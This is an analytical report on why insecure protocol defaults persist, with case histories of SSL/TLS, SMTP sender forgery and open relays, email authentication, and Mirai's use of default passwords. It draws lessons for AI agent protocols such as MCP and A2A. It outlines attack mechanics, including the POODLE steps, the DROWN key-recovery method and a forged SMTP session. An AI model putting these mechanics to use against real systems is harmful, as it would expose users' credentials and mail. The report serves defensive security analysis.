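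But the breach would also cost travellers and hotels $4 million, which adds $80,000 to the expected loss. Refusing the old services would inconvenience travellers, say by $30,000 a year. Refusal therefore costs everyone together $80,000 and prevents an expected loss of $100,000. The company still has no financial reason to refuse them, because most of the harm falls on other people. With these numbers, the old version survives whenever p is between 2 and about 6 percent, even though removing it would be better overall.

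The services make a similar calculation. Suppose a hotel earns $20,000 a year through assistants and would have to pay $5,000 to upgrade. If one assistant that brings in 10 percent of this business refuses the old version, the hotel loses $2,000 a year and may not upgrade. If assistants that bring in 40 percent refuse together, it loses $8,000 and upgrades. Each upgrade lowers p, so the remaining assistants lose less by refusing. The change can therefore succeed if several companies agree on a date to refuse the old version, even if none would start alone, or if one company is big enough to act by itself.

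### Why old versions survive

When a connection fails with the new version, a client may fall back to an older one. The user notices nothing, so the operator of the faulty server has little reason to fix it. An attacker who can interrupt the first attempt may also be able to force both sides onto the weaker version, as happened with SSL. In that case, keeping the old version endangers connections to modern servers too, which raises L.

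For a long time, some servers in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones, could not handle messages using an extension called EDNS. The software querying them would retry without it. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes how this turned the extension off for those servers. In 2019, DNS software makers and operators agreed on a "flag day" and removed the workaround. The change took an enormous amount of coordination and left most clients unable to reach a small number of servers. A2A also has a built-in fallback, for requests without a version header.

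An early default can become hard to change because firewalls and other devices on the network may block messages they do not recognise, even if both ends support them. TCP Fast Open, a way to start connections faster, could not be deployed even though very few network paths rejected it. Multipath TCP, which sends data over several routes at once, has done better because the connection continues without the feature if something blocks it. That fallback works for features that improve speed, but if a security feature turns off when blocked, an attacker can remove it by blocking it.

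Fixing an old, abandoned server means finding whoever runs it and persuading them to act, which may be impossible. Even when old equipment wears out, its replacement may have to work with other old equipment. George Stephenson took the track width of the first modern railways from coal tramways near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes still use it. Puffert explains that railways rarely replace all their track and trains at once, so new trains have to fit the old track.

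**Optional security.** A connection usually works just as well without a security feature, so many developers leave the feature out. Clients then cannot require it without losing those connections. For example, if few hotels sign their Agent Cards, an assistant that accepts only signed cards has a p close to 1. Its signature-checking code also gets little use, so bugs in it may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

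### What makes a fix spread

A protocol can succeed without being secure. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) concluded from eight case studies that the most important factors were meeting a real need and being *incrementally deployable*, meaning early adopters benefit even if nobody else has changed. Good design and security had little effect at the start. HTTP began with a login method that sent passwords unencrypted. The first version of SSH, used to control computers remotely, let an attacker in the middle of a connection intercept it. Both spread widely, and later work fixed some of HTTP's weaknesses and many of SSH's.

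Thaler and Aboba's eight chosen cases cannot show how much each factor matters, but MCP's history fits the factors well. MCP met a need, developers could use it with a single server, and its authentication rules came later. Thaler and Aboba found that a protocol can survive security flaws if it is easy to extend, but that flaws in a protocol with limited room for extension tend "to be deadly".

The same factors can help predict which fixes will spread. An assistant that runs local servers in a sandbox, or that fingerprints tool descriptions, protects its users immediately, even if no server changes. But MCP's check against mix-up attacks doesn't protect a client that implements it until the authorisation server supports it too. When they have a choice, maintainers should prefer fixes that protect whoever installs them.

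Thaler and Aboba also found that protocols spread most easily when the people who have to install or manage them are the ones who benefit. Fixing an unsafe default often doesn't meet this condition, because a server's operator has to do the work while its users get most of the protection.

A protocol can be hard to change even if it was designed to be extensible. Thomson and Pauly found that the parts of a protocol most likely to fail are those nobody uses. Email programs constantly receive header fields they don't recognize, so they are built to ignore them, which makes new fields easy to add. TLS had a sensible way to announce a new version, but many servers and network devices handled it so badly that TLS 1.3 had to use a different one.

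One remedy is *greasing*, in which clients occasionally include meaningless values that servers should ignore. If a server breaks on one, the bug shows up before anyone depends on a real new value. Greasing has uncovered problems in TLS, but it tests only a small part of what a real change requires, and somebody has to notice and report the errors.

By this reasoning, one benefit of MCP's frequent new versions is that they forced developers to handle change while the protocol was young. If the maintainers later made no changes for several years, developers might begin to write servers that assume the version number in each request never changes.

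### Conditions for lock-in

These conditions can be checked against the history of SSL, email and connected devices:

| Question | Lock-in is more likely if | Change is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from the flaw? | Mostly people who cannot fix it | Those who would install the fix |
| Who has to change? | Both ends of the connection | One end, which benefits immediately |
| Who can refuse the old version? | Many small clients acting separately | A few large clients, or many acting together |
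| Who maintains the software? | Nobody, or owners who rarely update | Active operators, or automatic updates |
| What happens without the safe option? | The connection works as usual | The connection fails visibly |
| Can the protocol be extended? | Only in ways that nobody has tested | In ways that ordinary traffic uses |

Defaults are easier to change for agents in some ways. A company that hosts an assistant on its own servers can change how it connects for all users at once, without asking them to install anything. If a few such assistants carry most of the traffic, they can press thousands of services to upgrade by refusing an old version. A model can also use a renamed tool straight away because it reads the list of tools afresh, whereas a typist has to relearn a changed keyboard. A server can support two versions at the same time, as Cloudflare's software did after MCP removed sessions.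 This makes the new version easier to adopt, but it also removes a reason to give up the old one.

Most network equipment cannot read agents' messages because they are encrypted, so it cannot easily block new types of message. But many companies put gateways between agents and their services, and a gateway that decrypts messages could reject any it does not recognise.

The other conditions are less favourable to change. Servers belong to many separate operators, some of whom have been slow to update. Local servers run on users' own computers, so hosting the assistant centrally does not update them. Authentication is optional, and a connection works without it. Travellers bear most of the harm from a stolen token or a leaked booking, and a company that refuses an unsafe hotel server may lose the booking to a rival assistant that accepts it.

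It is unknown how much business a company would lose if its assistant refused to connect to servers without authentication. The loss depends on how often assistants use those servers, which can't be inferred from their share of all servers because many are only tests. If they carry 1 percent of connections, the company would lose little business by refusing them. At 20 percent, it would probably need its competitors to refuse them at the same time. The companies that run the largest assistants could calculate the percentage from their own logs.

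## What happened when a standards body took over SSL?

Netscape, maker of the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed and shipped the encryption protocol Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) on its own. The IETF took it over and published a successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), in January 1999. Almost 16 years later, nearly every popular encrypted website still accepted SSL 3.0, Netscape's version from 1996. Browser makers had to decide whether to keep connecting to servers with outdated encryption.

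### From Netscape to the IETF

Netscape wanted people to feel safe sending a credit card number to an online shop. *TLS*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, describes digitally signed purchases as the best solution in principle, because a shop could prove what the customer had ordered. But banks would have had to link each customer's signature to a card. Netscape was not a bank, but it could add encryption to its own browser and server software.

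Netscape was also working with Microsoft, IBM, Visa and Mastercard on a joint payment standard called SET. *Internet TAO* (Fox, 2002), an essay by a Microsoft employee, says SSL "decisively derailed" SET. SSL was simple, Netscape led the market and nobody wanted to wait for online shopping.

SSL 2.0 shipped in 1995, and researchers soon found flaws in it. Microsoft responded with PCT, a similar protocol that fixed some of the flaws. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, PCT annoyed much of the industry, which complained that Microsoft did not want to work with standards bodies. Netscape then designed SSL 3.0. Its last published version is dated 18 November 1996, 21 months after the SSL 2.0 specification.

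With two competing protocols, a shop might have had to support both or turn some customers away. Netscape and Microsoft agreed to let the IETF write a single standard in an open process. Participants argued about the name. Hoffman (1996) complained on the mailing list that nobody could pronounce TLS, STLP, PCT or SSL, and proposed SENT. The new name, TLS, helped the IETF avoid looking as if it had merely approved Netscape's work.

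In substance, though, TLS 1.0 was mostly SSL 3.0. The first draft by Tim Dierks and Christopher Allen came out in March 1997, and TLS 1.0 followed 22 months later. Dierks and Allen (1999) wrote in *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* that the differences from SSL 3.0 "are not dramatic". One difference was a newer method of detecting altered messages, which outside reviewers had recommended.

TLS 1.0 also left it optional for users to prove their identity. SSL let them do this with digital certificates, but issuing one to every internet user would have cost too much, so websites asked for passwords instead. Fox thought this left SSL unfinished. MCP's optional authorisation leaves a similar gap, although its maintainers can use OAuth, which did not exist in the 1990s.

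### What SSL 3.0 repaired

Before a browser and a server exchange private data, they go through a *handshake*, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the two sides settle on one and agree on a secret key. In SSL 2.0, nothing protected this list from tampering. An attacker between the two could delete the strong methods, leaving the browser to choose a weak one. The browser would still show a secure connection, but the attacker could record the traffic and break the encryption later.

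SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the handshake. Each side calculates a code from all the main handshake messages and a secret only the two of them know. If an attacker has changed the list of ciphers, the codes don't match and the connection ends.

The attacker might still have rewritten the browser's first message so that it appeared to come from an SSL 2.0 browser. Paul Kocher devised a defence, which Wagner and Schneier (1997) describe in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol*. A browser that supported SSL 3.0 put a fixed pattern into filler that was normally random. If a server that also supported 3.0 found this pattern in a 2.0 connection, it refused to continue.

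This let companies keep SSL 2.0 for old browsers without endangering new ones. Wagner and Schneier still worried about servers that mixed the two versions when resuming a connection. They expected the problem to be "irrelevant in the long term when servers stop accepting SSL 2.0 connections", but millions of servers still accepted them twenty years later.

### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of software with strong encryption. SSL therefore included "export-grade" modes, which kept only 40 bits of the key secret. That left about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

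Export editions of browsers used weak encryption by default, and customers could not fix this in the settings. Wagner and Schneier called the export modes "the common case". Careful review by a standards body could have limited the damage, though it would not have changed the law. SSL 2.0 also unnecessarily cut the keys that detect altered messages to 40 bits. SSL 3.0 kept those keys at 128 bits or more, even in its export modes.

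The IETF carried export modes over into TLS 1.0. The government relaxed its rules around the end of the 1990s, but many servers kept supporting the weak modes. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks that relied on them, called FREAK, Logjam and DROWN. By then, server operators gained almost nothing from export-grade encryption and only had to turn it off.

### Fourteen years from replacement to prohibition

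The IETF published TLS 1.1 in 2006, mainly to fix weaknesses in how TLS 1.0 encrypted data in blocks. TLS 1.2 followed in 2008 with stronger algorithms, and TLS 1.3 in 2018. It took much longer to prohibit the old versions:

| Old version | Replacement | Formal prohibition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | SSL 3.0, November 1996 | March 2011 | 14 years 4 months |
| SSL 3.0 | TLS 1.0, January 1999 | June 2015 | 16 years 5 months |
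| TLS 1.0 | TLS 1.1, April 2006 | March 2021 | 14 years 11 months |
| TLS 1.1 | TLS 1.2, August 2008 | March 2021 | 12 years 7 months |

The average gap is about 14 years 7 months, more than four times the IETF's median time to publish an RFC in 2020. It measures how long the IETF permitted each version, and many users had moved on well before the ban. But the IETF had meant to act sooner. Its 1999 standard included a warning that browsers would "with all due haste" lose the ability to open connections in the SSL 2.0 format, according to a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. Twelve years later, *Prohibiting Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Version 2.0* (Turner and Polk, 2011) banned the version.

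### POODLE: forcing a browser back to 1996

A server that doesn't support the newest version of TLS should choose an older one that the browser supports. Some servers had bugs that made the connection fail instead, so browsers retried with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0.

In October 2014, Google researchers published an attack that used this fallback. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, showed how to steal a login cookie, the code that keeps a user signed in to a website:

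1. The victim uses a network that the attacker controls, such as fake hotel Wi-Fi, and opens a page containing the attacker's script.
2. The attacker blocks the browser's TLS connections to the victim's bank until it falls back to SSL 3.0.
3. The script makes the browser send many requests to the bank, each including the encrypted cookie.
4. In each request, the attacker replaces the last encrypted block, which contains only filler, with a copy of a block containing part of the cookie.
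5. The bank's server rejects most of these requests but accepts about one in 256. Each acceptance reveals one character of the cookie.

POODLE would need about 5,000 requests to recover a 20-character cookie. It works because SSL 3.0 does not fully check the padding in encrypted messages. TLS 1.0 specified what the padding must contain in 1999, so the IETF had published a repair more than 15 years before POODLE, but browsers and servers had kept SSL 3.0 as a backup.

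When Google disclosed the attack, 96.9 percent of the encrypted websites among the million most popular supported SSL 3.0, according to Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment*. Of these 560,486 encrypted sites, 1,186 supported no newer version. (Censys gives this as 0.02 percent, but its counts make it 0.2 percent.) A browser that refused SSL 3.0 would therefore have lost access to about one popular encrypted site in 470. The loss would have been greater on company networks and old devices, since 2.8 percent of all encrypted servers on the public internet supported only SSL 3.0.

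Google recommended a partial fix that avoided this loss. The browser adds a marker when it retries with an older version, and a server that supports a newer one rejects the marked connection. This protects a connection only if both the browser and the server have the fix. Google's browser and servers had used it since February, but *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014) also announced a plan to remove SSL 3.0 from Google's products entirely within months.

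Many website operators disabled SSL 3.0 soon after the disclosure. Ristić reported in *Cryptography & Security Newsletter* that one survey found support had fallen by 37.4 percentage points to 60.6 percent by November. Large networks that deliver other companies' websites, including Akamai and Cloudflare, were among the first to disable it. The IETF banned SSL 3.0 about eight months after the disclosure. Barnes, Thomson and colleagues (2015) explained in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* that it lacked the extensions through which TLS had received several of its security fixes.

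### DROWN: danger from a version nobody used

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that a server that still accepted SSL 2.0 could expose even people who used the latest version of TLS. Up-to-date browsers did not use SSL 2.0 by then, so the risk had seemed limited to people with very old software.

Suppose a hotel chain's website uses TLS 1.2, while its mail server shares the website's private key and still accepts SSL 2.0. An attacker records customers' connections to the website, each protected by a secret that the browser encrypted with the website's public key. The attacker then sends altered copies of each encrypted secret to the mail server, which can decrypt them with the shared private key.

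An SSL 2.0 server replies before the other side has proved that it knows the secret. In export-grade mode, only 40 bits are unknown, so the attacker can try every possibility and work out from the reply whether the altered copy had the right format. Each valid copy reveals more about the original secret. After about 40,000 connections to the mail server, the attacker could decrypt roughly one in 1,000 recorded website connections. The computing took under eight hours and cost $440.

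Aviram and colleagues found that 6 million of 36 million web servers with encryption, or 17 percent, still accepted SSL 2.0 five years after the IETF banned it. Including servers that shared keys with those, 11.5 million, or 33 percent, were open to the attack. A faster version, which exploited bugs in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, took less than a minute and worked against 26 percent of servers.

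Browsers already refused SSL 2.0, so their makers could not fix this by blocking it. OpenSSL's developers instead changed the library so that an operator could no longer set up a vulnerable server. By 2019, SSL Labs, a testing service, estimated that 1.2 percent of servers were still vulnerable.

### How TLS 1.3 removed old options

The IETF had started on TLS 1.3 before either attack became public. An early draft by Dierks and Rescorla (2014), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, is dated 17 April 2014, and the standard came out in August 2018. Researchers had looked for flaws in SSL after Netscape shipped it, but they looked for flaws in TLS 1.3 before it was published, as Huitema described.

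TLS 1.3 removed unsafe options, whereas earlier versions had mostly added better ones and left operators to turn off the bad ones. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) lists among the removed options the type of block encryption that POODLE attacked and the way of sending secrets that DROWN attacked. Operators therefore don't have to change any settings to keep these out of a TLS 1.3 connection. If an attacker pushes a connection down to TLS 1.2, a server that supports 1.3 also puts a marker in its reply, so the browser can recognise the downgrade and stop.

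Network equipment that mishandled new version numbers forced some awkward changes. A TLS 1.3 browser labels its first message as TLS 1.2 and lists the versions it really supports in an extension. It can also send a "change cipher spec" message, left over from SSL 3.0, only to make the exchange look more like older versions to this equipment. In the 1990s, this message signaled the other side to turn on encryption, and Wagner and Schneier found that an attacker could sometimes disable protection by deleting it.

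TLS 1.3 spread quickly, largely because a few cloud providers and content delivery networks adopted it, according to earlier research cited in *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026). Its share was 84.7 percent for content delivery networks and 75.7 percent for other servers in traffic logs analysed in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (2026). *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested about a million domains three times between July 2025 and March 2026, and 68 percent completed a TLS 1.3 handshake every time. Some of the others had ordinary connection problems, so the share that supports TLS 1.3 is probably higher.

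*Operationalising Post Quantum TLS Automated Configuration Profiling and Hybrid PQC Deployment* (2026) reports that 21.8 percent of 5,982 server configurations still permitted TLS 1.0 or 1.1, five years after the IETF prohibited both. The figure comes from configuration files, not a scan of live servers. A server can permit a version without using it, but after DROWN, operators have little reason to assume that an unused version is harmless.

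### Vendor, committee or installed base?

Netscape made the worst flaw, the unprotected list in SSL 2.0. Outsiders found it quickly, so a review before release would probably have caught it. The flaw behind POODLE was also Netscape's, but it was much harder to see. Wagner and Schneier examined that part of SSL 3.0 closely and found no attack on its secrecy, so a committee might well have missed it too. Netscape repaired SSL 2.0 in 21 months, about as long as the IETF took to turn its first TLS draft into a standard, even though the IETF changed little in the draft.

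The IETF's main failing was leaving old options in place. It kept export modes in TLS 1.0 and allowed fallback to SSL 3.0. It then took seven years to publish TLS 1.1. Fox argued that the handover to the IETF froze the design in 1996 because Netscape no longer had a commercial reason to improve SSL. The long wait for TLS 1.1 fits that argument, but Netscape was also losing the browser market and might have stopped investing anyway. The IETF later produced TLS 1.3, a thorough redesign that would have been hard for one company to impose on its rivals.

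Most of the delay came from existing sites, whose operators had added newer versions without removing SSL 3.0. In 2014, 99.8 percent of popular encrypted sites already supported something better. Removing SSL 3.0 brought no visible benefit and might have locked out a few visitors. Support for it fell rapidly after POODLE, which suggests that many sites could have removed it years earlier with little harm.

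MCP's policy for retiring features applies only to the specification. A server can keep supporting an unsafe feature after the specification drops it, as millions did with SSL 2.0. OpenSSL's response to DROWN suggests that the official MCP libraries should drop the feature too, so that operators who update their software lose it without changing a setting.

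## Why did email stay open to forged senders and spam for decades?

Netscape designed SSL on its own, but openly published protocols can have unsafe defaults too. Jon Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California, published the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) in August 1982, and servers still use it to exchange email. It let anyone send mail under any address, and let servers pass on mail for strangers. Administrators closed most of those servers to strangers within a few years of the first big spam campaigns. Forged addresses lasted much longer, and Gmail did not require senders to authenticate their mail until about 40 years after Postel's specification.

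### A forged message, line by line

Suppose a fraudster wants the traveller to believe that the Barcelona hotel needs a new card number. Under the rules in Postel's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (1982), the fraudster's computer connects to the traveller's mail server and sends these lines:

| Line sent | Server's reply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `HELO hotel.example` | `250` | Names the computer that is connecting |
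| `MAIL FROM:<desk@hotel.example>` | `250 OK` | Gives an address for error reports |
| `RCPT TO:<traveller@post.example>` | `250 OK` | Names the recipient |
| `DATA` | `354` | Asks to send the message |
| `From: desk@hotel.example`, the text, then a line with only a full stop | `250 OK` | Sends the message and marks its end |
| `QUIT` | `221` | Closes the connection |

The fraudster typed the hotel's name all three times it appears. The server checks only the recipient and replies `550` if no such user exists. Postel meant the opening greeting, `HELO`, to help computers confirm which machine they had reached, but a computer can put any name after it. The traveller usually sees only the `From` line, which SMTP treats as part of the message.

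The specification also allowed *relaying*, in which a server accepts mail for someone elsewhere and passes it on. Postel let each server refuse, but most did not, for good reasons. Some networks could not connect directly, and relaying also made email "extremely robust", according to guidance from RIPE, a forum for network operators, because a server with better information could correct another's mistakes. The Domain Name System (DNS) and better connections later removed the need, but mail software kept relaying.

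SMTP's original defaults were set before the IETF was formed in 1986, so its review could not have prevented them. But the IETF was responsible for email standards well before spam became a serious problem, and it left both defaults in place.

### How the open relays closed

Around 1997, a company called Cyber Promotions began sending spam on a massive scale, according to Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013). When administrators blocked its servers, it sent the spam through other companies' servers instead. Most were *open relays*, which accepted mail from anyone to anyone. A spammer could upload one message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would send it to all of them.

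In February 1999, the IETF published *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999), which proposed that a server accept a message only if the recipient belonged to one of its own domains or the server had authorised the connecting computer. The document required software to be able to refuse other relaying, but did not require it to do so by default.

Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, tested 500 randomly chosen mail servers on each of five dates, to see whether they would deliver a stranger's message:

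| Date | Servers that delivered it |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 0.4% |

The decline began before the IETF's advice. It was probably faster in this sample than elsewhere, because Hoffman drew the servers from subscribers to an email trade association's mailing lists. Spamhaus reports that the number of active open relays grew through 2001 and levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002.

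CircleID describes loud arguments among administrators over whether closing open relays was necessary, or even a good idea. Volunteers published blocklists of open relays' network addresses, and servers that used a list refused all mail from those addresses, including legitimate mail. Operators whose users' messages began to bounce had a strong reason to fix their servers, as Associated Press' *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* (2006) describes. Developers also changed their software so that new installations refused to relay strangers' mail by default. Both blocklists and safer defaults helped, but the surveys cannot separate their effects.

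Closing relays did not reduce spam. Information Security News reported that about 90 percent of spam went through open relays in 2001, but less than 1 percent did by December 2006. Only 6.4 percent of the servers in Hoffman's sample were open at the start of 2001, so a small minority must have been enough to carry most of the spam. Lindberg had warned that spammers would find the last 1 percent of relays or connect directly to each recipient's server. From about 2003, spammers increasingly used virus-infected computers instead.

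Open relays also made a partial return, and Spamhaus listed about 4,000 of them in 2012 and 2013. Many belonged to companies that had put a firewall or security appliance in front of a properly configured mail server. Every message then appeared to come from the appliance, which the server was set to trust, so the server relayed it. An MCP server that trusts every request from its company's gateway could fail in the same way.

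These are some estimates of spam's share of all email:

| Period | Share | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 8% | Brightmail |
| July 2004 | 65% | Brightmail |
| 2010 | 89.1% | MessageLabs |
| 2011 | 70.5% | Symantec |
| 2025 | 45.0% | Kaspersky |

The Brightmail figures come from the Congressional Research Service (2006), and the later ones from the SANS Internet Storm Center, Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008* and Kaspersky (2026). The companies measured different parts of the world's email, so small differences between their figures mean little. Scientific American links the 2011 fall to the shutdown of two botnets (networks of infected computers), not to any change in email standards.

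### MARID and Microsoft's patents

In 2004, an IETF working group called MARID (MTA Authorization Records in DNS) was developing a standard that would let a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. If the hotel had published such a list, the traveller's server could have detected that the fraudster's computer was not on it. The group was due to submit the standard that August.

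One proposal, Sender ID, used a method that Microsoft was trying to patent. Microsoft offered a free licence, but the Apache Software Foundation, which produced the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin, rejected its terms on 2 September in *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004). Open-source licences normally give the same rights to everyone who later receives the code. Rights under Microsoft's licence were not transferable, and a company that wanted to redistribute the software had to contact Microsoft, which would then learn about its competitors' plans. Apache also objected to adopting a standard so quickly with little experience of using it.

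In an updated statement that the IETF received on 14 September, Microsoft (2004) listed pending patent applications likely to cover the combination of two MARID drafts. The applications were in the United States, Europe, Japan, China, Korea and India. The IETF's steering group (IESG) closed the MARID working group eight days later.

Patents were only part of the problem. According to IESG's *WG Action* (2004), participants had disagreed from the start about what the record should contain and how servers should check it. Data from existing deployments had not shown any option to be "obviously superior". The disagreement resembles the long deadlocks in Farrell and Simcoe's model, which occur when both designs are good. The steering group chose to let people try several designs and review the results later.

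The process did reveal the patent claims before mail software depended on the design. But the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), one of the competing designs, became an experimental RFC only in 2006 and a Proposed Standard in 2014, almost ten years after MARID closed.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Three methods now add the missing checks, using records that domain owners publish in the DNS:

| Method | First RFC | What the receiving server checks | What a fraudster can still do |
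|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 2006 | Whether the domain in `MAIL FROM` authorised the connecting server | Put their own domain there and the hotel's in the `From` line |
| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | 2007 | Whether a domain's digital signature matches the message | Sign with their own domain |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) | 2015 | Whether the domain in the `From` line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Use a similar-looking domain or a stolen account |

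DMARC also lets the hotel ask other servers to deliver failing messages anyway, mark them as spam or reject them, according to SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*. The first option, a policy of `none`, lets the hotel collect reports and find mistakes in its own setup before it risks losing real mail. But `none` blocks nothing, so a count of domains with DMARC records overstates how many are protected.

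Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. When a mailing list adds a footer, it changes the message and breaks the DKIM signature. If the hotel's policy is to reject failures, some guests may never receive a genuine message, so the hotel has a reason to keep its policy at `none`.

None of the three methods stops spam from a correctly authenticated domain. The fraudster could register `hotel-refunds.example`, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC properly, and pass every check. Authentication still helps, because a server that blocks a domain with a history of abuse can be fairly sure it is blocking the right one. But the Congressional Research Service reports that in 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission found signs of falsity in the sender, subject or text of 66 percent of 1,000 spam messages. Even perfect sender checks would therefore have missed at least the other third.

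The added checks also make email more complicated. Bush (2025), in *is it just me or*, removed the text and basic headers from one message and found 55 lines left over. Bush complained that much of this material verified the servers along the route, when the important question was whether the named author had sent the message. The criticism is fair for SPF and DKIM, which usually identify a domain and not a person.

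### Why senders finally adopted authentication

For years, many domain owners did not publish even an SPF record, and they could usually still deliver their mail without one. Earlier scans cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 44.9 to 54.1 percent of the million most popular websites, and on 25 percent of a much larger set of domains. The scans used different methods, and one left out sites without mail servers, so they do not show a trend.

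Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from every sender in 2022, and unauthenticated messages to its users fell by 75 percent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's rules cover anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement, which includes temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that break the rules.

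Google reported that unauthenticated messages fell by another 65 percent, or 265 billion, in 2024. If the two figures cover the same period, about 143 billion still arrived. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, which relays Google's figures, also reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of that year. The timing strongly suggests that the rules worked, though Valimail sells DMARC services and benefits if they look successful.

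These figures measure authentication, not spam. Google's rules also accept a DMARC policy of `none`, so a company can comply without asking mail providers to reject messages that forge its domain.

The bulk-sender rules worked much like the blocklists, because companies that did nothing had more trouble delivering their own mail. But Google could impose its rules on hundreds of millions of mailboxes at once. In minutes from the IETF's DKIM group, one participant feared a fragmented email system with a rule of "No, DKIM, no entry", and another replied that it might already be too late to prevent this. The group said it would prefer solutions that small operators could deploy as well as large ones.

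### Email standards in 2026

DMARC became an IETF standard on 19 May 2026, when the IETF published *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026). The 2015 version was only informational. The revision took the working group more than seven years, according to The Rejected Folder's *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters*, over twice the IETF's median time for an RFC in 2020. People had already deployed DMARC widely despite the delay.

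The IETF is now working on DKIM2, which should fix two weaknesses in DKIM. Postbox Services' *DKIM2* explains that a DKIM signature does not record whom a message was for, so a spammer can take one validly signed message and send it to thousands of people. The second weakness is that mailing lists often break signatures by changing messages. Under DKIM2, anyone who changes a message has to record the changes, so the receiving server can undo them and check the original.

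An earlier fix for forwarded mail, called ARC, asked each forwarder to state whether the message had passed its checks on arrival. Word to the Wise's *DKIM2* (2026) reports that most receivers cannot use or trust those statements. The IETF had planned to retire ARC, but in November the DMARC group's chair proposed waiting until DKIM2 was finished, according to Touil's *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* (2026). The IETF was also preparing to test DKIM2 on its own mailing lists, according to Touil's *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists* (2026).

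The IETF's agenda that month included four email working groups and two email BoFs. *IETF Backs MTA Hooks Working Group for Mail Filter API* (Touil, 2026) reports that one BoF voted 21 to 4 to form a group on how mail servers communicate with their spam filters.

### Was the openness worth it?

Openness helped email spread, because anyone could run a server and write to anyone else without permission. The U.S. Congress praised email's "low cost and global reach" even in the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, which it passed to control spam.

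Recipients and their providers bore much of the cost of spam. In 1999, Lindberg calculated that a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one provider would take up 100 megabytes, so 40 such mailings would fill a disk of the time. Many customers also paid for the time it took to download the spam.

However, most of the benefit came from accepting mail from strangers, which does not require letting them use someone else's name. Similarly, A2A could stay open to unfamiliar agents without accepting unsigned Agent Cards.

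Sender checks would have been harder to include in 1982 because all three modern methods use the DNS, which did not exist until the following year. Adding them would have been easier in the late 1980s than in the 2000s, since far fewer servers would have needed to change. But there was very little spam then, so few operators would have seen a reason to do the work.

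## Did rules for internet-connected devices end default passwords?

Google could make senders authenticate their mail by refusing to deliver unauthenticated messages. No company has that power over cheap security cameras, which work just as well with a bad password, so governments eventually passed laws. California's rules took effect in January 2020. The UK's followed in April 2024, more than seven years after criminals used default passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders. The rules changed what manufacturers may sell, but not the devices already in people's homes, and there is still no reliable count of the default passwords that remain.

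### Why makers used one password for every device

A maker that gives every camera the same password can load identical software onto each one and print a single manual. Unique passwords need an extra step in the factory and a label on each device. Security updates cost more, because the maker has to keep paying engineers after the sale.

Few buyers would have noticed the difference. Two cameras with the same picture quality look alike in a shop, and people assume that connected devices are secure, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Even buyers who understood the risk had little reason to pay more, since a hijacked camera can keep filming while it attacks someone else's website.

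### How Mirai spread

Mirai, the malware that made this risk famous, appeared on 1 August 2016. An infected device contacted random internet addresses to find devices that accepted logins through Telnet, an old method of remote control. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, another program logged in and installed Mirai, and the newly infected device began searching too. A device whose factory login was on the list had about a one in six chance of infection in each round of ten guesses, and well over an 80 percent chance after a dozen rounds.

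In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the malware for seven months by recording traffic to 4.7 million internet addresses set aside for monitoring. They recognized Mirai's probes because a normally random number in each one matched its destination address. They recorded 116 billion such packets, when chance would have produced about 86. Because devices often change addresses, the researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices scanning at the start of each hour. They also used decoy devices to collect copies of the malware, while the network company Akamai ran a program that posed as an infected device and logged the commands it received.

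The Mirai botnet had 64,500 devices after 20 hours, 200,000 to 300,000 in September and about 600,000 at its peak in late November. The peak came just after a new variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, so unique passwords would not have prevented every infection, although Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes all 600,000 to default passwords.

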